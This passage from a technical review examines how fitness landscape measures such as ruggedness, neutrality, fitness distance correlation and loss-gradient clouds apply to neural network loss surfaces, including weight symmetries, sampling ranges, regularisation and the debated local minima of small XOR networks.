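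For each encoding, Iman and colleagues ran 50 random walks of 5,000 points, with steps of length 0.05 in random directions. They measured autocorrelation and the share of steps that changed fitness by no more than a tolerance. The tolerance was 0.1% of the difference between the largest and smallest changes in fitness, counting falls as negative.

All five landscapes were smooth by this measure, with ρ(1) above 0.90 and correlation lengths above 95 steps. By Weinberger's formula, a correlation length of 95 requires a ρ(1) of about 0.99. The encodings differed more clearly in neutrality. The finger-based encoding had large plateaus and the longest correlation lengths, while the direct, note-based and one-number learned encodings had little neutrality.

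Some of this difference may come from the step size. Every step had the same total length, but the finger-based encoding has five times as many variables as the direct one, so each of its variables moved less than half as far. For a piece with 100 single notes, a rough calculation gives a 20% chance that a step leaves the whole fingering unchanged with the direct encoding and a 53% chance with the finger-based one. If each variable moved as far in the finger-based encoding as in the direct one, the 53% would fall to about 24%.

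Iman and colleagues also compared the measures with the performance of several optimisers. When the optimisers solved each piece separately, genetic algorithms tended to do worse on more neutral landscapes, while CMA-ES tended to do better. CMA-ES adapts the size and direction of its steps during the search. When the optimisers solved two pieces at once and shared information between them, neutrality became a stronger predictor of performance. Iman and colleagues caution that these are correlations and that they tested only one kind of discrete problem.

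## Neural network weight spaces measured by random samples

Training a neural network is a continuous optimisation problem, so analysts can apply the same walks and samples to it as to the Rastrigin function. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the products, adds another adjustable number called a bias, and passes the total z through an activation function. Two common activation functions are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which ranges from 0 to 1, and tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. Neurons in the layers between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden neurons.

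Each point in the search space is one complete setting of the weights, and researchers usually count biases as weights. A network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and three outputs then has 20 weights leading into the hidden layer and 15 leading into the outputs, so its search space has 35 dimensions. Training minimises a loss, such as the sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and the correct answers, and the resulting landscape is called the loss surface.

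### What sets weight spaces apart

*A Survey of Advances in Landscape Analysis for Optimisation* lists several ways in which weight spaces differ from most optimisation problems, including their size and their lack of natural bounds. Even small networks can have thousands of weights. A variable in an engineering problem usually stands for something limited, such as a length or a budget, but a weight can be any real number. Uniform sampling requires a minimum and a maximum value, so the analyst has to choose them.

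The loss also depends on which examples the analyst uses to calculate it. Training usually works through the data in small batches. If each step of a random walk used a new batch, the differences between batches would look like ruggedness. Using the whole training set at every point avoids this problem, but each evaluation then takes a lot of computation.

Unlike most of the search algorithms discussed so far, neural network training can calculate the gradient, which gives the slope for every weight at once, so it doesn't have to test random neighbours to find improvements. In a space with m dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically about 1/√m of the steepest slope, or 5% for a network with 341 weights. A random walk can therefore be a poor measure of how much the gradient guides training.

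Networks are trained to do well on new examples, and the loss on those examples forms a different landscape from the training loss. The survey reports that Choromanska and colleagues found that training and test loss became less correlated as networks grew. The global minimum of the training loss is therefore of limited use, because it probably isn't the global minimum of the test loss.

### Equivalent weight settings

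Many weight settings produce the same outputs. Swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes their order but not the network's outputs. A layer of h neurons has h! possible orders.

A second symmetry exists if the activation function is odd, as tanh is, which means that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias then flips the sign of its output, and flipping the signs of its outgoing weights cancels the change. This can be done or not for each neuron separately, which gives 2^h combinations. If the neurons all differ and all affect the output, the number of equivalent settings is

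h! · 2^h

For example, a network that calculates 3 tanh(x) + 5 tanh(2x) has two hidden neurons and eight equivalent weight settings. One of them calculates 5 tanh(2x) − 3 tanh(−x). Four hidden neurons give 384 equivalent settings, and ten give about 3.7 billion. With several hidden layers, the total is the product of the numbers for each layer. Bosman describes the redundancy from sign flips as growing linearly with the size of the layer, but each added neuron doubles it.

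Other activation functions have different symmetries. The sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the sign flip still works if the biases in the next layer change to compensate. ReLU, which returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, has a scaling symmetry instead of a sign symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so equivalent settings form continuous curves along which the loss is constant.

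Symmetry complicates several of the measures. A count of minima includes every copy of the same solution, and measures based on distance to an optimum can lose most of their information. For example, a network with one tanh neuron calculates v·tanh(ax). If an optimum is at a = 2 and v = 3, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are at squared distances of 5 and 25 from it, even though they have the same loss. The average, 15, is their squared distance from the origin, 2, plus a constant, 13, so it depends only on how far the settings are from the origin.

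The constant is the same for every such mirror pair, so if the sampled range is symmetric around zero, any correlation between loss and squared distance to (2, 3) can come only from a link between loss and distance from the origin. The same argument applies to larger tanh networks, except for the biases of the output neurons. Measuring the distance to the nearest equivalent copy of the optimum would avoid this problem. With one hidden layer, an analyst can find that copy by matching the neurons of the two networks, without checking all h!·2^h possibilities.

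### A student network and its teacher

Fitness distance correlation (FDC) requires the global minimum, which researchers rarely know for real data. Gallagher's *Fitness Distance Correlation of Neural Network Error Surfaces* (2001) therefore used an artificial task. In Bosman's account, Gallagher generated a "teacher" network with random weights and trained a "student" network to copy its outputs. The teacher's weights would give the student zero error, so they are a global minimum. The analysis indicated that plateaus are an integral part of the loss surface.

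Bosman and colleagues instead report that Gallagher used the weights from each pass through the training data as sample points and measured their distances to the optimum that training had found. Such a sample includes more of the regions that matter to training than a uniform sample does, but it favours steep regions and depends on the training algorithm.

The reference point matters because of the symmetries. If the teacher's weights are (2, 3) and the student reaches (−2, −3), the student computes the same function as the teacher, but its weights are still about 7.2 away from the teacher's. Measuring distance to the teacher's own weights would wrongly suggest that the student had failed.

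### Changing the sampled range

*Search space boundaries in neural network error landscape analysis* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2016) tested how much the measures depend on the range of weights. Bosman's thesis gives the details. The study used four classification tasks: identifying iris species (35 weights), diagnosing diabetes (81), identifying types of glass (150) and diagnosing heart disease (341). Each network had one hidden layer, sigmoid activations and a squared-error loss.

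To see which weights training reaches, the researchers trained each network 30 times with stochastic gradient descent. All the weights started between −1 and 1, and after 1,000 iterations they lay between about −15 and 15. In an earlier study that Bosman cites, particle swarm optimisation produced a much wider range of weights on the iris task, between −200 and 200.

They then sampled weights between −N and N, with N rising in factors of ten from 0.001 to 1,000. For a network with m weights, they used 10m walks of 1,000 steps for the gradient and ruggedness measures, and 10m uniform samples of 1,000 points for the searchability measures. They averaged the results over 30 repetitions.

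| Measure | N up to 0.1 | From 0.1 to 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient, Gavg | Mostly steady | Mostly steady | Steady on iris and glass, higher on diabetes and heart |
| Gradient variation, Gdev | Mostly steady | Mostly steady | Rises on all four |
| Ruggedness, small steps (FEM₀.₀₁) | 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises, but less than with large steps | Rises further |
| Ruggedness, large steps (FEM₀.₁) | 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises above 0.5 | Rises further |
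| Searchability, FDCs | Highest | Drops sharply on most tasks | Falls further |
| Misleading information, ILns | Lowest | Rises | Rises further |

By these measures, the surface is smooth and searchable near the origin and becomes rugged and hard to search further out. However, the steps also grew with the range. A small step was at most 1% of the range, or 0.00002 when N was 0.001 and 20 when N was 1,000. As on the Rastrigin function, longer steps can miss fine detail, so the study can't separate the effect of larger weights from that of larger steps.

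Gdev was larger than Gavg even when all the weights were between −0.001 and 0.001. Bosman attributes this to a staircase-like surface with sudden jumps between levels, but the loss of a sigmoid network is smooth and almost linear over such a small range. A simpler explanation is that some weights affect the loss much more than others. When all weights are close to zero, changing a hidden neuron's incoming weights has almost no effect, because its outgoing weights multiply its output by nearly zero. Changing an outgoing weight or an output bias has a much larger effect.

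In the heart network, only 11 of the 341 weights lead into the output. If those 11 had equal slopes and the rest had zero slope, Gdev would be about 5.5 times Gavg even without any jumps. In the iris network, where 15 of the 35 weights lead into the outputs, the ratio would be only 1.15. This could also partly explain why Bosman found a wider gap between the two measures in larger networks.

The researchers repeated the measurements with weights between 0 and N, which leaves out most of the mirror-image solutions. By the FDCs measure, these ranges were more searchable than the symmetric ones. The other results were less consistent. On wide ranges, for example, Gavg fell on the glass task but rose on the heart task. Bosman recommends measuring several ranges, including the range where training starts and the range that training explores.

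### Flat regions near and far from the origin

van Aardt and colleagues applied their neutrality measures, M1 and M2, to neural network classification tasks and confirmed that saturation causes neutrality. A neuron is saturated when its activation function is so close to its upper or lower limit that changing the input barely changes the output. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at z = 0, but only about 0.000045 at z = 10. Large weights make large values of z more likely, so random changes to a saturated neuron's incoming weights often have almost no effect on the loss.

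According to Bosman, the study found that neutrality increased when the range extended to −10 and 10 or beyond, as expected from saturation. It also found high neutrality when all weights were between −0.1 and 0.1, where sigmoid neurons are not saturated. Small changes to small weights have little effect on the loss, but M1 and M2 rescale the loss along each walk to run from 0 to 1, so a slight but steady slope should not count as flat. The result for small weights may therefore depend on how the study applied the rescaling.

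These two kinds of flatness affect training differently. A gradient method can follow a faint slope if it points in a consistent direction, and training usually starts near the origin anyway. In a saturated region, the gradient for many weights nearly vanishes, so training slows. Bosman adds that saturation can hinder algorithms that don't use gradients.

### Adding a penalty for large weights

Regularisation changes the loss surface deliberately. It adds a penalty to the loss, often to discourage large or unnecessary weights, so that the network does better on new examples. Bosman and colleagues studied a form called weight elimination, where the loss is

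squared error + λ · Σ (w²/w₀²) / (1 + w²/w₀²), summed over all weights w

The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the threshold w₀ determines which weights count as large. Before the penalty is multiplied by λ, a weight equal to w₀ adds 0.5 to it, a much smaller one adds almost nothing, and a much larger one adds nearly 1. If w₀ is 0.01, weights of 0.1 and 1 add 0.990 and 0.9999, so the penalty is almost flat except for a narrow dip around zero. If w₀ is 1, the same weights add 0.01 and 0.5, so the dip is much wider.

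Bosman and colleagues used the iris and glass networks and a smaller diabetes network with 68 weights. They tested 13 values of λ from 0.000001 to 1 and 15 values of w₀ from 0.000001 to 5, or 195 combinations for each network. For each combination, they measured the surface with weights between −1 and 1. They also trained the network for 1,000 iterations on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. All results are averages over 30 runs.

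The penalty had little effect on the surface when λ was below 0.001. With a stronger penalty, ruggedness rose with w₀ up to a peak near 0.01 and then fell, for both small and large steps. Values of w₀ between 0.001 and 0.01 gave the most rugged surfaces and the lowest average training and test errors, though the paper's conclusion gives a wider range, from 0.001 to 0.1. FDC fell as ruggedness rose and recovered after the peak. It was highest on the flattest surfaces, where training did poorly, and Bosman and colleagues judged it the least useful of their five measures.

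The gradient measures agreed better with the training results. Networks tended to make fewer classification errors when Gavg was larger than Gdev, which indicates steep but fairly even slopes. They did poorly when both were small or when Gdev was much larger than Gavg.

### Does ruggedness make training difficult?

Bosman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can search very rugged surfaces efficiently and may be more resilient to local minima than researchers had suspected. Their results show that training can go well despite a high ruggedness score. They are weaker evidence about local minima, because a high FEM doesn't mean that a search would get trapped. The weighted sum of bits, for example, has a high FEM but only one peak.

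The added ruggedness comes from the penalty, which has one dip for each weight, centred on zero. The dips don't depend on one another, so the penalty on its own has only one minimum. A random walk enters and leaves different dips at different times, which can produce a varied series of rises and falls. The height of the peak may depend partly on the step size. Small steps changed each weight by up to 0.02, so a walk would often jump over dips much narrower than that and cross wide ones gradually. Step size can't fully explain the peak, though, because large steps were ten times as long and gave a peak at about the same threshold.

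The threshold itself, rather than the ruggedness, could also explain the low errors. Bosman and colleagues suggest that very small thresholds created plateaus that made training difficult. But where the penalty is flat, it adds only a constant to the loss and leaves the slope of the squared error unchanged. The steep sides of the dips may be more harmful. The penalty's steepest slope is about 0.65λ/w₀, which is 65 when λ is 0.001 and the threshold w₀ is 0.00001. At the learning rate used for the iris network, 0.1, a single step there could change a weight by 6.5. With the same λ and a threshold of 0.01, the change could be only 0.0065.

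The penalty may also explain why FDCs was misleading. With a high threshold, the penalty adds a broad bowl centred on the point where all weights are zero. A slope towards this point can count as good guidance under FDCs, but a network with all-zero weights gives the same output for every input, so it can't classify anything.

The samples also covered only part of the space that training could explore. Bosman and colleagues measured the surface for weights between −1 and 1 but did not limit the weights during training, and trained weights in the boundary study had reached magnitudes of about 15. Samples between −5 and 5 gave similar results but still did not cover that range. The study also included only three small networks, so the relationship between ruggedness and error may not hold for larger ones.

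### The low-loss regions that random samples miss

Uniform samples contain few points with low loss, even in very small networks. Bosman showed this with the XOR task, where the network must return 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had only nine weights, each between −10 and 10. She ran 100 simple random walks and 100 progressive ones of 1,000 small steps each, and the same number of shorter walks with large steps. The average error was around 0.45 and the lowest around 0.2. The walks found almost no points with an error near zero and missed the regions where the network classified all four possible inputs correctly.

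These regions exist, since gradient-guided walks reached them, and measurements there gave different results. With large steps, FEM was 0.46 on the progressive random walks and 0.65 on the gradient-guided ones, so the random walks underestimated the ruggedness of the regions that training visits. With small steps, they overestimated it, with an FEM of 0.31 compared with 0.20 on the gradient-guided walks.

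Choosing a wider range doesn't solve the problem. If weights are sampled uniformly between −15 and 15 in the iris network's 35-dimensional space, only about one point in 10^41 has every weight between −1 and 1, where training starts. The weights in such a sample have an average magnitude of 7.5, so many neurons are likely to be saturated. A range can therefore include every trained network and still produce samples unlike any of them. A narrow range around the origin covers where training starts but not where it ends.

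Random search, which draws points independently and keeps the best, does poorly for the same reason. Malan and Cleghorn (2021), in *A Continuous Optimisation Benchmark Suite from Neural Network Regression*, compared it with three population-based algorithms, including particle swarm optimisation and CMA-ES. Each of the 324 tasks was to fit one of 54 mathematical functions with one of six kinds of network, which had 41, 261 or 481 weights. Each algorithm could evaluate 5,000 weight settings per run and made 30 runs per task. All three did significantly better than random search. Adam, a popular gradient method, did better still on most tasks.

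Researchers can study low-loss networks by random sampling if the task is small enough. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses Guess and Check, which draws random weights and keeps only networks that make no errors on the training data. If the weights are uniform over a fixed range, the success rate is proportional to the volume of weight space that fits the data perfectly. For comparison, a function that assigns one of two labels at random fits n examples with probability 1/2^n, which is about one in a million for 20 examples and one in 10^30 for 100. A random neural network's chance can be higher or lower than this. It can be lower with few examples because random networks tend to give every input the same label.

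Even the low-loss networks that random sampling finds may differ from trained ones. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that work well on new data occupy much more of the weight space than those that work poorly, so training is more likely to reach them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. In other experiments, randomly sampled solutions generalised poorly.

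Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that these results conflict because the experiments used different amounts of training data. They estimated the joint distribution of training and test accuracy over the weight space of binary networks, using a sampling method designed to reach rare combinations. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. With more data, randomly sampled solutions may therefore resemble trained ones more closely, but they also become harder to find, because each added example can only reduce the volume of weights that fit all the examples.

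## Minima and basins in small neural networks

The nine-weight XOR network is small enough to study by proof as well as by sampling, yet researchers have long disagreed about whether its loss surface has any local minima. In 1998 Leonard Hamey published *XOR has no local minima*. A year later, Ida Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Egbert Boers traced the suspected minima to regions bordered by saddle points, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), Mehta, Zhao and colleagues found minima whose number grew with the size of the hidden layer. They warn that earlier studies often built the loss function differently, so the surfaces may not be directly comparable.

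### What the proofs cover

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network* (1996) studies a network with one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output, and proves that every stationary point is either a minimum with zero error or a saddle point.

The usual XOR network, called 2-2-1, has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, used the weak definition of a local minimum, which requires only that no nearby point is lower. They found regions of such minima where one or both hidden neurons are saturated for at least two of the four input patterns. However, the boundary points of these regions are saddle points, and a strictly decreasing path leads from every finite weight setting to zero error. Fukumizu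 and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, conclude from this work and Hamey's that the supposed local minima lie at infinite weights and that none exist at finite weights.

Rounding can easily make such a surface appear to have a minimum. The sigmoid of 20 is about 1 − 2 × 10^−9. Arithmetic with seven significant digits rounds this to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0, while arithmetic with sixteen digits keeps a small slope. This fits Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers' remark that experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima".

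With a third hidden neuron, the XOR network does have local minima with non-zero error. *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network* (1999), by the same two researchers, describes a region of them. This region was a counterexample to a supposed proof that such minima cannot exist in a network with one fewer hidden neuron than training examples.

Saddle points are far more common than minima even in small networks. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, Coetzee and Stonick (1996) used an algorithm that finds stationary points one after another, and reported an extreme ratio of saddle points to local minima on two small test problems.

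### Minima inherited from smaller networks

Fukumizu and Amari proved that local minima can exist in networks with one hidden layer, whatever the loss function. They start from the best setting of a network with one fewer hidden neuron and split a hidden neuron in two. Both copies keep the original's incoming weights, and their outgoing weights add up to the original's. For example, an outgoing weight of 6 could become 2 and 4, or −1 and 7. Every split gives the same outputs, so the splits form a line of equal loss, and every point on this line is stationary.

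Whether these points are minima depends on a matrix calculated from the training data and the curvature of the activation function. Let s be the first copy's share of the outgoing weight.

- If all the matrix's eigenvalues are positive, the splits with s between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddle points.
- If all are negative, the splits with s below 0 or above 1 are local minima and the rest are saddle points.
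- If some are positive and some negative, the whole line consists of saddle points.

The theorem assumes that the smaller network's minimum has a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues. In a network with one input, one output, two hidden neurons and no biases, the matrix is a single number, and Fukumizu and Amari note that local minima then always exist.

The mixture of minima and saddle points on one line can also explain plateaus in training. Training on one example at a time makes the steps noisy, so the weights can drift along the flat stretch of minima for a long time. When they reach the saddle points, they can escape and the loss drops. This resembles a search drifting along a neutral network until it finds a portal.

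### Walks that follow the gradient

Random walks on the XOR surface almost never reached low loss, but walks guided by the gradient did. Bosman developed these progressive gradient walks for neural networks:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
2. For each weight, draw a random length between 0 and ε.
3. Decrease the weight by that length if its gradient is positive, and otherwise increase it.
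4. Record the new point and repeat from step 1.

Suppose the gradient is 0.8 for one weight and −0.001 for another, and the random lengths are 0.005 and 0.014. Because only the signs of the gradient matter, the first weight falls by 0.005 and the second rises by 0.014, although the loss depends much more on the first.

Unlike gradient descent, the walk does not slow down as the slope levels off, so it keeps moving around a minimum and samples the surrounding basin. But it can step over a basin narrower than ε, and its steps get longer as weights are added. With ε = 0.02, a typical step is about 0.035 long in a network with nine weights and about 1.0 in one with 7,960.

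### Loss-gradient clouds

*Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2020) plots the sampled points as a loss-gradient cloud, with the loss on the horizontal axis and the length of the gradient vector on the vertical axis. Stationary points lie on the horizontal axis. Those with zero loss are global minima, and those with a higher loss may be local minima, saddle points or maxima. A stationary attractor is a group of points that reaches the horizontal axis at one value of the loss.

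The eigenvalues of the Hessian give the curvature at each point. At a stationary point:

- if all eigenvalues are positive, the point is a minimum
- if all are negative, it is a maximum
- if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point
- if any eigenvalue is zero, Bosman and colleagues treat the test as inconclusive

For example, x² + y⁴ and x² + y³ both have eigenvalues of 2 and 0 at the origin, but only the first function has a minimum there. (A zero eigenvalue does no harm if the others already have mixed signs, since the point must then be a saddle.)

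A cloud does not show distance, so separate minima with the same loss appear as a single attractor, including copies of a minimum that come from weight symmetries. The number of attractors is therefore the number of distinct loss values at which the walks found a stationary point.

The eigenvalue test is also valid only where the gradient is exactly zero, which is rarely true at sampled points. For example, the loss 0.25 + e^−w, with a single weight w, keeps falling however large w becomes. But at w = 10 the slope is only −0.000045 and the curvature is positive, so the point looks like a minimum with a loss of 0.25.

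### Measuring where a walk stalls

The same study estimates how often and for how long walks get stuck. For each walk, the procedure is:

1. Rescale the losses to run from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a window of w steps and smooth the losses with a moving average, T′ᵢ = αTᵢ + (1 − α)T′ᵢ₋₁, where Tᵢ is the loss at step i and α = 2/(w + 1).
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the whole smoothed walk, which serves as the threshold.
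4. Slide the window along the walk and calculate the standard deviation inside it. An unbroken run of values below the threshold is a stagnant region.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for w = 6, 8, …, 20, and keep the window that gives the longest average region.

n_stag is the average number of stagnant regions per walk, and l_stag is their average length in steps. On a simulated walk of about 100 steps with three flat stretches, l_stag was 18.75 with a smoothing window of 6, reached its maximum of 22 with a window of 8, and fell to 12 with a window of 20. Too little smoothing breaks up a flat stretch, while too much makes its ends look sloped.

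These measures do not count minima. If 100 walks stall at 100 different minima, n_stag is 1, as it would be if they all stalled at the same one.

The procedure can find a stagnant region in a walk that never stalls. If the loss falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps, its standard deviation is about 0.29 over the whole walk but about 0.006 over a window of 20 steps. Every window is below the threshold, so the steady descent counts as one long stagnant region. Bosman and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure gives wrong results for walks without stagnation and may find several stagnant regions in a chaotic walk. An n_stag of 1 is therefore weak evidence of a basin unless the cloud also shows one.

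### Squared error and cross-entropy

Bosman and colleagues used these tools to compare squared error with cross-entropy, another common loss function. For a single output o between 0 and 1, cross-entropy is −log o if the correct answer is 1 and −log(1 − o) if the correct answer is 0.

Squared error and cross-entropy differ most when a network's output is far from the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and a sigmoid output neuron gives 0.01. The slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's total input is about −0.02 for squared error and −0.99 for cross-entropy. Squared error is nearly flat there, so a walk can stall at a high loss. Solla, Levin and Fleisher had already predicted from a theoretical analysis in 1988 that squared error would have more local minima and cross-entropy steeper slopes.

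The study used seven classification problems: XOR (9 weights), iris species (35), diabetes (81), glass (150), breast cancer (321), heart disease (341) and MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images (7,960). Each network had one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. Each problem had 10 walks per weight, or 90 for XOR and 79,600 for MNIST. The walks started with weights between −1 and 1 or between −10 and 10, but could leave that range. They took either 1,000 steps with ε at 1% of the starting range or 100 steps with ε at 10%.

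On XOR, both losses had four stationary attractors from the narrow start. Most walks with small steps went first to the attractor with the highest loss, then to one of the other three, and did not move between those three. Accordingly, n_stag was 1.89 for squared error and 2.04 for cross-entropy. From the wide start, squared error had six stationary attractors, four of which included points with only positive eigenvalues. Cross-entropy still had four, three of which included such points.

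Bosman and colleagues conclude that XOR "definitely" has convex local minima. For squared error, this is hard to reconcile with Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers' proof, which covers the same 2-2-1 network. A possible explanation is that some of the attractors are regions where the loss behaves like 0.25 + e^−w, which has a tiny slope and positive curvature at large w but no minimum at finite weights.

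The table gives the results on the training data for iris.

| Starting weights | ε | Steps | n_stag, squared error | l_stag, squared error | n_stag, cross-entropy | l_stag, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 849 | 1.01 | 820 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 1.00 | 76 | 1.00 | 73 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1.29 | 796 | 1.00 | 953 |
| −10 to 10 | 2 | 100 | 1.03 | 74 | 1.01 | 85 |

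The clearest difference is in the third row, where walks stalled more often on the squared-error surface than on the cross-entropy surface, but for less time on average. The clouds are consistent with this. From the wide start, squared error had several stationary attractors on iris, while cross-entropy had only one, at the global minimum. The same was true of diabetes, glass, cancer and heart disease.

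Points with only positive Hessian eigenvalues became rarer in the larger networks. On glass, walks from the narrow start found them only near the global minimum and only with small steps. On cancer and heart disease, every point sampled from the narrow start had both positive and negative eigenvalues. Little can be inferred from this about the shape of the surface, because a single negative eigenvalue among 341 is enough to make the signs mixed. The study did not calculate Hessians for MNIST, since each would have had about 63 million entries.

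### How well the low-loss points generalise

Bosman and colleagues also measured the loss on test data. On several problems, the test loss rose as the training loss approached zero, so moving closer to the global minimum made the network worse on new examples. On iris, the test loss near the cross-entropy minimum was about ten times the training loss. The gap was smaller for squared error, and they concluded that squared error is more resistant to overfitting.

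Part of that gap comes from the scale of the two losses. If a network gives the correct class an output of 0.0001, that output adds about 1 to the squared error but 9.2 to the cross-entropy. A few confident mistakes can therefore raise the test cross-entropy a lot without changing accuracy much.

Squared error and cross-entropy are more evenly matched on accuracy. The study's preprint, Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), lists the accuracy at the end of the walks for every problem except XOR, in tables headed "classification errors". Across six problems and four combinations of start and step size, each loss had the higher test accuracy in 12 of the 24 cases. Cross-entropy did better in five of the six cases with a narrow start and small steps, and squared error did better in five of the six with a wide start and large steps.

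The MNIST results need particular caution. The loss was calculated on batches of 100 images during the walks, and test accuracy was only 44% to 62%, even when training accuracy was above 98%. This suggests that the network fitted a small set of images on each walk, so the sampled loss surface may differ considerably from that of the full training set.

### Activation functions, width and depth

*Empirical Loss Landscape Analysis of Neural Network Activation Functions* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2023) repeats the analysis with tanh, ReLU and ELU in the hidden layer, using cross-entropy. ELU returns z if z is positive and e^z − 1 otherwise, so it keeps some slope for negative inputs. On XOR, all three functions had four stationary attractors when walks started in the narrow range and took small steps, but the landscape around the attractors differed. Tanh walks did not move between the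 convex minima. ReLU walks were less likely to get trapped away from the global minimum, but became erratic with larger steps.

ReLU had both the most points with only positive eigenvalues and the most with zero eigenvalues. The zeros occur because a ReLU neuron in the 2-2-1 network can output 0 for all four patterns. Small changes to its two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight then usually have no effect, so four of the nine weights contribute no curvature. ELU had the fewest flat points and the most consistent performance on test data.

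The clouds also split into two groups, one with low loss and steep gradients and the other with higher loss and gentler gradients. Bosman and colleagues interpret these as narrow and wide valleys. On iris and heart disease, they measured saturation directly and found it higher at points with zero eigenvalues, many of which were in the steep group. Steep points often did poorly on test data, but on iris, from the wide start, they did better than the others for ReLU and ELU. The study suggests that some saturated networks are in effect smaller networks with their unnecessary neurons switched off.

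Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures*, varied the width and depth instead, with ELU throughout and two walks per weight. On XOR with one hidden layer, walks with small steps from the narrow start found:

| Hidden neurons | Stationary attractors | Attractors classed as local minima |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |

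Adding a second and third layer of two neurons left the number of attractors at four, but each new layer increased the largest gradients about tenfold. On MNIST, width helped deep networks most. With large steps and the wide starting range, widening the hidden layers from 10 to 100 neurons increased training accuracy from 61% to 87% with one hidden layer and from 15% to 91% with three.

The study concludes that width removes local minima, but the eigenvalue test cannot fully support this. Unnecessary neurons create directions in which the loss doesn't change, which produce zero eigenvalues. The local minima that Fukumizu and Amari construct by splitting a neuron always have at least one zero eigenvalue, because they lie along a line of equal loss. A classification that requires every eigenvalue to be positive would miss all of them. The fall from four attractors to two does not depend on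 the eigenvalues, but the attractor count is a count of loss values rather than minima.

### Counting minima directly

Mehta and colleagues searched directly for the minima, with methods that chemists use to find the stable shapes of molecules. Their XOR network had tanh hidden neurons and two outputs that gave the probabilities of the answers 0 and 1. With h hidden neurons, it had 5h + 2 weights. The loss was the average cross-entropy over the four patterns plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so it rules out minima at infinity and removes the flat directions that complicate the eigenvalue test.

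The search had three stages:

1. Change the weights of a known minimum at random, descend to a new minimum, and accept or reject it according to its loss. Repeat many times and keep the distinct minima.
2. Place a chain of points between two minima and refine its highest points into transition states, which are saddle points with exactly one negative eigenvalue.
3. Descend from both sides of each transition state to find which two minima it connects.

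Mehta and colleagues counted minima with identical loss as one, which removed the symmetric copies. They drew the results as disconnectivity graphs, trees in which each branch ends at the loss of one minimum. Two branches join at the loss that any path between their minima must reach, which shows the height of the barrier between them.

As the number of hidden neurons increased from one to six, the numbers of minima and transition states grew rapidly, as did the number of transition states per minimum. A stronger penalty reduced all three. At λ = 0.01, a network with six hidden neurons had only two minima besides the one where all weights are zero. One used all six neurons, and the other used three, with the rest disconnected. The all-zero setting gives both answers a probability of one half, and it was a poor local minimum for every network size and penalty tested.

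At λ = 10^−6, networks with one or two hidden neurons had other poor minima, which failed to separate the four patterns. With three or more, every minimum except the all-zero one classified the patterns correctly, and the differences in loss between minima were tiny. The graph's scale was 5,000 times smaller for three neurons than for two.

An extra neuron can also turn a minimum into a saddle point. Two hidden neurons are enough to solve XOR, and the solution is still stationary in a network with h hidden neurons if all the weights of the extra neurons are zero. But Mehta and colleagues found that the Hessian there has h − 2 negative eigenvalues, one for each extra neuron, so using those neurons can reduce the loss further.

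Minima with the same accuracy on the four patterns differed in how robust they were to changes in the inputs. Mehta and colleagues varied both inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 and mapped the outputs. Networks with more disconnected neurons were generally more robust, although some fully connected ones also did well.

### Do minima become fewer as networks grow?

Bosman and colleagues conclude from their seven problems that there are fewer local minima in higher dimensions. The problems differ in task, data and number of classes as well as in number of weights, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dimension. The architecture study avoids this problem by varying the width on XOR alone, but its result appears to contradict that of Mehta and colleagues, who found more minima in wider networks.

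A simple function shows how both can be right. In one dimension, (x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum at 0. If the loss is the sum of m such terms, one for each weight, it has 3^m stationary points, of which 2^m are minima. As m grows, the number of minima rises but their share of the stationary points falls. Minima make up two thirds of the stationary points with one weight, but only 1.7% (1,024 of 59,049) with ten. All the minima have a loss of 0 for any m, so a loss-gradient cloud would show them as one attractor.

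The XOR results fit this pattern. Mehta and colleagues distinguished minima by very small differences in loss, while a cloud would merge most of the minima they found in networks with three or more hidden neurons. Their networks also had a different activation function and a penalty, so the counts need not match in any case. (Low-loss paths between minima, which have been found in larger networks, raise the further question of whether such minima belong to separate basins at all.)

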